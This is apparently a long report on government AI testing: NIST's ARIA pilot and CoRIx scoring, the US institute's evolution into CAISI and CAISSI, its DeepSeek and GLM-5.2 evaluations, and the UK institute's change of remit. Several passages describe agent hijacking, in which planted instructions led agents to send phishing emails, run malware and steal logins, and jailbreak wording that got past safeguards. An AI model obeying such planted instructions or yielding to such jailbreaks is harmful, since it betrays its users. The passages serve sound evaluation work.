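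The design also called for annotators to rate every dialogue for utility, meaning whether the answers were of any use. They were to rate the remaining categories only if the dialogue contained a guardrail violation. These categories cover the quality of the content, the interaction between user and application, and the application's style. For example, an annotator might record that a false answer sounded confident or persuasive. The seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations, of which 964 were risk assessments.

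Annotators often disagree, so NIST's procedure includes calibration. They discuss difficult cases and try to settle differences by consensus in a formal review. If they can't, the design calls for keeping the separate judgements rather than taking a majority vote. The published counts changed a great deal between the two stages:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
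|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | Not listed |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | Not listed |

Among the definite answers, the share of violations fell from 29% (185 of 630) to 18% (49 of 267). Annotators may have decided that many apparent violations were not violations. But the second count is less than half the size of the first, so the fall could also reflect which judgements it includes. A violation rate quoted from this pilot is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which count it comes from.

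These judgements were also fairly easy, because whether a recipe contains nuts is close to a matter of fact. Annotators would probably disagree more about whether an answer demeans a group of people, which is the sort of question they would have to answer in a full test of bias.

### How CoRIx combines the evidence

NIST combines annotations and questionnaire answers in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Contextual robustness is an application's ability to keep working properly in different real-world situations and for users with different expectations. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

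CoRIx is a measurement tree, a structure that *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) formally defines. The raw data are at the bottom, and each point above summarises the points directly beneath it. Different ways of summarising can give different results from the same data. The paper gives an example with two pairs of data points, (1, 3) and (2, 2). If each summary is an average, both pairs score 2, and so does the whole tree. If each summary is the highest value, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the tree scores 3.

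In the pilot, the bottom of the tree holds the individual answers from annotators and testers. The layer above has a score for each question, the next has one score for annotators and one for users, and the one after that has a score for each testing level. The overall score for a risk is at the top.

The Meal Planner example in NIST's pilot report shows how this works. Model testing has no human users, so its score is the average of five annotator items, three on risk and two on utility. The other two levels average the annotators' score and the users' score:

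- Model testing: (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30
- Red teaming: (3.74 + 3.05) / 2 = 3.39, allowing for rounding
- Field testing: (3.56 + 2.03) / 2 = 2.80
- Overall: the highest of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80, which is 6.30

The rule of taking the highest score comes from the design document. Schwartz and colleagues offered it as a simple example for the pilot and left open whether other methods might suit ARIA better. All three of the published examples fit it:

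| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score came entirely from a script about hamburgers and hot dogs. The application would have scored 6.30 even if every red teamer and field tester had found it perfect. A simple average of the three published scores would have been 4.16. This is an odd result for a programme that NIST created to find out what happens when people use AI. It didn't happen with every application, since red teaming determined the score for Application A and field testing determined the score for Application B.

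A reasonable argument for taking the highest score is that a serious fault found by one method still exists even if the other two miss it. The design document also aims to avoid scores in which strengths conceal weaknesses, which can happen with an average. But the highest of several uncertain measurements tends to be too high, because it is often the one that chance has raised the most. A short script is especially vulnerable because a few bad answers can dominate its score.

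Application B shows a different problem. It got a relatively high "risk" score largely because users found it mediocre. Its overall score came from field testing, where the users' part was 5.00. Those users gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but their score for whether the application had revealed spoilers was 0.0, the lowest possible risk.

Even this result depends on the formula used. The published figures for field testers are consistent with taking the median of their five questionnaire items, although the design document had suggested an average. With an average, the users' part of the score for Application B would fall from 5.00 to 3.33, and the field testing score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then determine the overall score, which would be 3.55.

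The users may also have missed some spoilers, since a person who hasn't seen a series can't easily tell which details would spoil it. Annotators gave the same field tests 3.26 on the question about guardrail violations, compared with the users' 0.0. The two scores summarise answers in different ways, so the gap is only suggestive, but the June draft proposed to study gaps of this kind.

The applications scored almost the same on some items. On one annotator item about content, all three scored 4.69 in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. A travel planner, a television guide and a meal planner are unlikely to be so alike, so the scores may reflect the scale or the annotators.

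Readers can find these problems because NIST published the intermediate scores. If it had published only a single grade, nobody outside the agency could have seen that eight scripted prompts determined the result. Mark Przybocki, chief of NIST's Information Access Division, said in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number is often not enough to describe how a complex AI system performs.

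The tree is less useful for choosing between products. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and suitable summary rules have a partial ordering, which means one application ranks at least as well as another only if it is no worse at every point in the tree. If one meal planner does better in red teaming and another in field testing, neither ranks above the other. The method also has no way to calculate uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues consider it better suited to describing AI models than to comparing them. NIST warns readers not to compare the three pilot examples, because each involves a different application and task.

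### A fairness test without a fairness score

The example scores cover only one dimension of risk, called "validity and reliability." An application is valid here to the degree that its output meets the requirements for its intended use. This is different from construct validity, which is a property of the test.

The design document planned four dimensions for the pilot and eventually ten, with fairness and safety among its examples. The published examples have no fairness score, even though NIST introduced Meal Planner as a proxy for bias. The figure of 6.30 measures how badly one application met users' requirements, not whether some groups of users fared worse than others.

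NIST made this substitution easy in the pilot by deciding only after testing which annotation and questionnaire items would count towards which construct. Researchers who choose indicators afterwards can use only the data they happened to collect, and they risk choosing those that give a neat result. In future evaluations, NIST plans to match questions to constructs during design and to consider weighting some items more than others.

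### ARIA after the change of government

The design document appeared on 20 December 2024, a month before President Trump took office. The programme continued under the new administration, but its published results covered less than NIST had planned in 2024. The launch announcement listed validity, reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness, but the pilot's example scores cover only validity and reliability.

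Politics may have contributed to this, but the evidence is thin. NIST changed some of the vocabulary while President Biden was still in office. The June 2024 draft referred to "societal robustness" and to safe and unsafe behaviour by models, but by August NIST was writing about contextual robustness and permitted or prohibited outcomes. The pilot was also small, and it is sensible to start a new scoring method with a single dimension. The November 2025 report still describes Meal Planner as a stand-in for risks "such as harmful bias", four months after the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to DEI from its risk framework, so NIST had not dropped the subject from ARIA entirely.

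In the interview, Przybocki said the programme could serve any sector, from government services to critical infrastructure. Future versions are meant to let agencies and industries adjust the robustness scores to their own risk tolerance. An agency that handles benefit claims could weight fairness heavily, while another might leave it out.

NIST has since written a guide to the method, the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. NIST's online list of publications dates it to 18 September 2026 and describes it as an outline of the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Five of the manual's seven authors also worked on the 2024 design document. Reva Schwartz, who led the programme at its launch, is not listed as an author on the manual or the pilot report.

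Organisations that follow the manual will need a lot of human labour. The pilot needed about three annotations per dialogue, so at the same rate an evaluation with 10,000 dialogues would need around 31,000. Schwartz and colleagues hoped to automate part of this work, but only after validating the manual process. The change in the guardrail counts after calibration suggests that software trained on the annotators' first answers could report too many violations.

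NIST is also developing tests that need no human users. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which keeps its test data secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. The first tasks involve quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Participating companies will learn how their models compare with others on the same measures. In August, NIST published a draft of a more general evaluation framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October.

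## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

NIST meant ARIA's results to support the US institute's testing, but the two have had little in common. ARIA's researchers studied what happens when ordinary people use an application. The institute has mostly tested what the most capable models can do in fields such as hacking and biology. It has kept this focus under three names and two presidents, although the official reasons for it have changed a good deal.

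### A broad mission and narrower tests

The institute's early mission was broad enough to cover almost any kind of risk. When the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, it said staff would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. They would also provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts", which presumably include discrimination. By August 2024, the institute's official purpose was to develop AI safety as a science and address the dangers of advanced AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

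NIST announced the institute's first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. NIST promised work "across a range of risk areas" but did not name any.

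In the first pre-deployment tests, in late 2024, the US and UK institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to get around Claude's safeguards. Neither set of tests covered discrimination.

In November 2024, the institute also set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, none of which enforces employment discrimination or consumer protection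 law. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories. Members would develop tests and carry out red teaming together. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

The institute began concentrating on national security under President Biden. NAIAC had advised it not to concentrate on any single type of risk, but within a year its model tests had shifted heavily toward national security. Its written guidance was somewhat broader, because the July 2024 draft on misuse also covered child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

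A practical argument for this choice is that tests of weapons knowledge are much harder to do outside government than tests for bias. A university researcher can audit a public chatbot for hiring bias with an ordinary account and a list of names. Tests of weapons knowledge may require classified information, and pre-release access helps officials find a dangerous capability before the public can use it. Early access would also help with bias tests, though, since a developer can fix a fault more easily before companies build products on the model.

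### New instructions in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, in which he made American dominance in AI a national goal and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also told officials to write what became the AI Action Plan.

In March, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias. The agreement governed outside organisations' work with NIST, so it is weak evidence about the institute's own tests, but better evidence of which sort of bias NIST wanted help with.

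The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that censorship and regulation had long been presented as national security measures. He still kept national security as a subject, and TRAINS continued at the renamed center.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. It gave CAISI the job of studying frontier models (the most capable ones) from China and publishing evaluations of them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI was also to assess:

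- the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems
- how widely people adopt foreign AI
- the state of international competition
- security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems

The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* connects CAISI's first major evaluation with the Plan's call to test Chinese models for alignment with state narratives. The Plan includes that call in a section on free speech and American values, alongside the instruction to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's risk framework.

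Much of this work belongs to neither research tradition. Comparing American and Chinese models on mathematics problems helps show which country is ahead, but it doesn't measure discrimination or the risk of an epidemic. The 2025 changes therefore moved effort from social harm to catastrophic risk and also made international competition an official subject of testing.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

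On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, listed scores for several of the same systems. These are some of them, as percentages of tasks solved:

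| Subject and benchmark | Best US model listed | OpenAI's gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 | 77.6 |

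Lutnick said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking scores but not the general knowledge scores, where the gap is about one percentage point. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the full list. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run it. A company that needs an open-weight model might care more about the comparison with gpt-oss than the one with GPT-5.

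The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, to get it to follow them instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported hijacking rates of 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for American models in attacks aimed at two-factor login codes.

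CAISI then tried jailbreaking, the use of special wording to get around a model's rules. With a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is strong evidence that R1-0528's safeguards were weak, but not that its answers would make users more capable of causing harm.

The evaluation also found that one American model performed at a similar level to DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

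The evaluation came with a political message, and Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That message does not by itself make the measurements wrong, and a later CAISI result does little to support it. *NIST's CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that DeepSeek's newer model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

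### Is a test for state narratives a test for bias?

The narrative test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. CAISI expanded the question set for its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which explains the scoring more clearly. Each question has a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points, and a model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of them that its answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very low. R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

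The comparison between languages closely resembles a hiring audit. Researchers ask the same question and change only the language, as an auditor changes only the name on a résumé. Kimi gives more state propaganda to people who read Chinese than to people who read English, which is unequal treatment by language. The American models are a useful reference because they also learned from Chinese text. If censorship on the Chinese internet fully explained the difference, they should show a similar pattern.

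The test differs from most bias audits because CAISI's graders have to decide which statements are inaccurate or misleading. An auditor looking for racial bias doesn't need to know the right salary for a job, only whether two equal candidates get the same recommendation. CAISI's graders can easily judge a denial that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but it is harder to judge an answer about sovereignty when governments disagree.

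CAISI's list also covers only one government's talking points. A model could score zero and still repeat Russian or American official claims, so the score can't establish that the model is politically neutral. It is slightly unclear what the test measures. NIST calls it a measure of censorship, but a model that refused to discuss Tibet would be censored without agreeing with any talking point.

The Trump administration had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, yet the DeepSeek evaluation included a test for misinformation. The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to American officials judging what Americans say, but not to their judging a foreign government's propaganda. Still, anyone who accepts the DeepSeek result accepts that a federal agency can identify and count false political content.

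Compliance with domestic rules on ideological bias is harder to measure. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two conditions for LLMs that agencies buy. A model should be truthful when users want facts, and developers should not build in partisan or ideological judgments. The order gives DEI as an example of an ideology that could distort a model's answers. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order in agency contracts.

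The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, then drafted a contract clause for AI systems. The clause would give the government the right to test these systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The GSA did not tell FedScoop how it would score such content or whether it would publish the results.

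Testers could base a test of neutrality on the hiring audit. They could ask for a speech in favour of a tax rise and a speech against it, then check whether the model refuses one side more often or writes a weaker speech for it. This would be ordinary bias measurement, with political opinion in place of race or sex. Deciding whether a single answer is ideological would be much harder, since that depends on what the grader regards as neutral. Singh and colleagues raised the same difficulty about who defines problematic behaviour.

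The two kinds of bias test can also conflict. For example, a developer might adjust an image generator to show more women as chief executives. NIST's Generative AI Profile treats the original underrepresentation of women as a bias problem, but an official applying the 2025 order could treat the adjustment as bias. A neutrality test also cannot replace a fairness test, because a chatbot with no detectable politics could still recommend lower salaries for women.

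Not all of CAISI's later evaluations cover state narratives. The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), on a model from a Chinese company, adds security and safeguards but has no section on narratives.

### How CAISI measures a national lead

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined the results of many benchmarks into one scale with a method that education researchers use to mark exams, item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

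pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from which models solved which tasks, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, but the gap was only about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its test suite before seeing the results and included some tests that developers could not have trained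 on.

A single scale can't show that a model is good at mathematics but mediocre at hacking, and it doesn't directly measure harm. The GLM-5.2 report is more useful for assessing harm. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so these results measure the strength of the safeguards, not uplift. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards.

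### More agreements, fewer publications

In March 2026, CAISI and the GSA announced a partnership to test AI tools before federal agencies use them. CAISI would help choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests in real government workflows. This sounds closer to sociotechnical testing than any of the institute's other work after 2024. Such tests could reveal, for example, that staff trust a summary tool that omits important facts. The partnership's stated aims were faster adoption, security and confidence in the tools, and FedScoop could not establish whether the tests would also look for ideological bias.

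CAISI then announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

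Forty evaluations is a lot for a small office, but NIST did not list them with the announcement, so readers cannot tell from the total how thorough they were or which risks they covered. The announcement's title mentions only national security.

The consortium reappeared in the same month as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It had grown to about 280 members, but NIST had never published records of its meetings or achievements, as FedScoop noted. The trade news site ExecutiveGov describes the six new task groups:

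- **Testing standards:** preparing early drafts of standards that private standards bodies can develop further.
- **Annotation:** helping to build a set of tools for assessing AI risks and impacts through ARIA.
- **Evaluation methods:** identifying gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- **Bias and limitations:** working with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and system vulnerabilities.
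- **Documentation:** writing standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** sharing new approaches to measurement in that field.

NIST says the fourth group, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", is meant to support the use of LLMs in intelligence analysis. That makes it a poor substitute for work on hiring or lending, although its title could suggest a return to fairness. The ARIA group is more relevant to harm-centred evaluation. No group is dedicated to discrimination, although one is dedicated to chemical and biological security.

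In early June 2026, Trump signed an order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), he assigned the design of a classified benchmarking process to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Some officials thought the order duplicated the work of CAISI, which already tested unreleased models.

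White House officials then told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials had also told CAISI to take down the May announcement. CAISI kept testing models internally. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it as sidelined but not under threat, with little influence over that summer's decisions to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

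It is unclear how complete the halt was. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July and cites a market value from 17 July, so CAISI was still working on it weeks after the reported instruction. Either officials made an exception or NIST released it later. In August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

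### "Super intelligence" and a chemistry test

The third name came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reports his reasoning that the old term no longer does justice to the technology.

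Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order applies the new term to everything the legal definition of AI already covered, but also asks officials to propose a new definition within 60 days. For now, a simple spam filter could count as super intelligence. The day after the order, NIST updated its main AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI that autumn, but the new name gives little indication of what the institute tests.

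DualChem is a better guide. Scale AI published this chemistry benchmark on 28 October, having worked on it with the institute under a partnership dating from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process can make either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

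Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

This tests safeguards more realistically than a list of obviously criminal requests, since a careful attacker would disguise the purpose. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but accuracy alone can't show that. The reported tests did not compare people doing chemistry with and without an LLM, a comparison Hong and colleagues did make for biology.

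On 24 November, CAISSI published a draft on this problem, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The draft is numbered NIST SP 2400-801, while the institute's earlier draft on benchmarks was NIST AI 800-2, so the new series may be a way to keep "AI" out of the title. Guidance on uplift is overdue, given how much Zhang's results differed from those of Hong and colleagues.

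The draft also shows that the institute had not stopped publishing altogether. However, the public learns much less from guidance on how to test a model than from test results.

### The argument over the narrower remit

Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, called independent and rigorous measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". Part of the government's case is that only a government can do some of this work. Federal agencies have the classified knowledge and secure facilities for such tests, and a developer may be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if it trusts the recipient to protect it. Supporters also point to China. At a January 2026 hearing, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte called American leadership in AI essential to growth and national security, particularly while the Chinese Communist Party tries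 to undermine it (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

The institute's small budget strengthens this case. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. An office with that budget can't test every model for every harm, and other agencies already enforce discrimination law.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology group Upturn said the purpose of government testing becomes unclear if companies are also encouraged to test themselves or hire outside evaluators.

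Toh's point about secrecy is the stronger one. The institute had tested very little for civil rights harms before 2025, so the change of government ended little such work, though it made a broader programme less likely. Secrecy, by contrast, caused a real loss in 2026. There are good reasons to withhold the questions that reveal weapons knowledge, but much weaker ones to withhold every summary of how a model performed. A remit made up largely of security topics makes it easier to withhold both, whereas few officials could argue that a hiring audit had to be classified.

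Opinions differ more on the institute's move towards the White House. The administration planned to transfer three senior officials there and blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, CNA reported in October. Some people quoted by the Associated Press feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings. Others thought the institute might gain influence and funding.

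Both parties in Congress want to give CAISI more money. A bill that would establish it in law had unanimous support in the House science committee and would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios agreed in July that it needed more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. On a budget of $10 million, a serious programme of bias testing would probably have to replace some of the work on weapons or hacking, but cost would be a much weaker reason to leave it out if the budget were $100 million.

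## The UK institute's change of remit

Unlike its American counterpart, the UK institute began with an explicit commitment to test for bias. On 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the new body would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. He was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

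Sunak had two reasons for creating a state body. Only the companies that made AI models were testing them for safety, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He also thought that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The first reason applies to bias as much as to weapons, because a developer has no more reason to publicise its model's biases than its dangers.

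### What the institute set out to test

The following month, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then ran the institute, put the promise in writing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Under "Evaluation priorities", it lists four areas that early tests would probably cover: capabilities that criminals or attackers could use, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

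The entry on societal impacts includes biased outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. DSIT expected to do some of this testing after a model's release, with usage data and incident reports. It also planned to build on work by outside groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation in London.

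By February 2024 the institute had a research director for societal impacts, the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Its chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), in the *third progress report*, called the "sociotechnical evaluation" of the most advanced models the institute's first major project. He listed societal impacts as one of four testing areas, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. He described the area more vaguely than DSIT did, saying it covered how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, and he did not mention bias.

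### A test of career advice

Four days later the institute published a bias test (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different school interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, a proxy for social class. They had an LLM act as the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommend a main career based on what it had learned during the friendship.

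In the example with published figures, the teenager was interested in French and history. When the parents were affluent, the LLM recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74% respectively.

This is the same design as a hiring audit, with class in place of race. The researchers chose careers because different advice could lead to different earnings, whereas many earlier bias tests did not measure any clear harm to the user. It is hard to see why a shortage of money should favour history over diplomacy, though someone might defend the LLM by saying that a good friend takes family finances into account.

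The gap of 80 percentage points comes from a single example. The institute did not name the model or say how many times it ran the test, and it gave no figures for the comparison between boys and girls. No real teenagers took part, so the result cannot show whether anyone would follow the advice.

The institute also repeated a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, using the same prompts on a larger set of newer models and taking the first 12 images from each. The pictures had become sharper, but the stereotypes remained, and some requests for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

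The institute had prepared this work for the Bletchley summit, and warned that the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust research. The same caution applies to its early work on catastrophic risk. With the security company Trail of Bits, it examined whether LLMs could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Experts broke an attack into separate tasks and scored the LLMs on each, but they had no comparison with people working without an LLM, whereas the bias test had included a proper comparison.

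Other early results on misuse were more alarming. Working with another company, Faculty AI, the institute found that users could get past an LLM's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of LLMs rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Anyone deciding where to assign a small team of researchers would have noticed that trend. The bias results showed a persistent problem but gave no comparable sign that it was growing.

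### Bias drops out of the tests

In April 2024 the institute tested five publicly available LLMs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the tests covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. They left out only one of the four areas Hogarth had announced in February, societal impacts. The institute's joint tests with the American institute later that year did not cover discrimination either.

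The career-advice test appears to be the only bias test of an LLM that the institute has published. In the same document, its researchers said they would extend the work by studying more realistic conversations, particularly their psychological effects and what people come to believe. The institute was therefore already moving from testing for bias towards studying influence on people a year before ministers changed its name.

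The institute's grants for systemic AI safety, which concern the effects of AI on the institutions and services that use it, continued to cover social harm for longer. David Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute invited applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI for transport or emergency services. Outside researchers could therefore get public money to study discrimination while the institute's staff tested models for other things.

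All of this happened before President Trump returned to office, and the April tests took place under Sunak's Conservative government. So neither Trump nor the Labour government elected in July 2024 can have caused the institute to leave bias out of those tests.

### Three official texts

On 14 February 2025, the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government published the announcement in a press notice, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons select committee on science and technology, and made a written statement to Parliament the same day.

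| Text | On bias and free speech | On what was changing |
|---|---|---|
| Press notice, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | Its work "won't change", but it has a "renewed focus" |
| Letter to the committee, 24 February | It "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" | The change meets "public expectations" of such a body |
| Written statement, 24 February | Its work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias | The name better reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on" |

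Kyle's department described the institute's future work in the press notice and the letter, but in the written statement Kyle described what it had supposedly been doing all along. Hogarth likewise said in the press notice that the institute had focused on security "from the start". A DSIT spokesperson went further and told the news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

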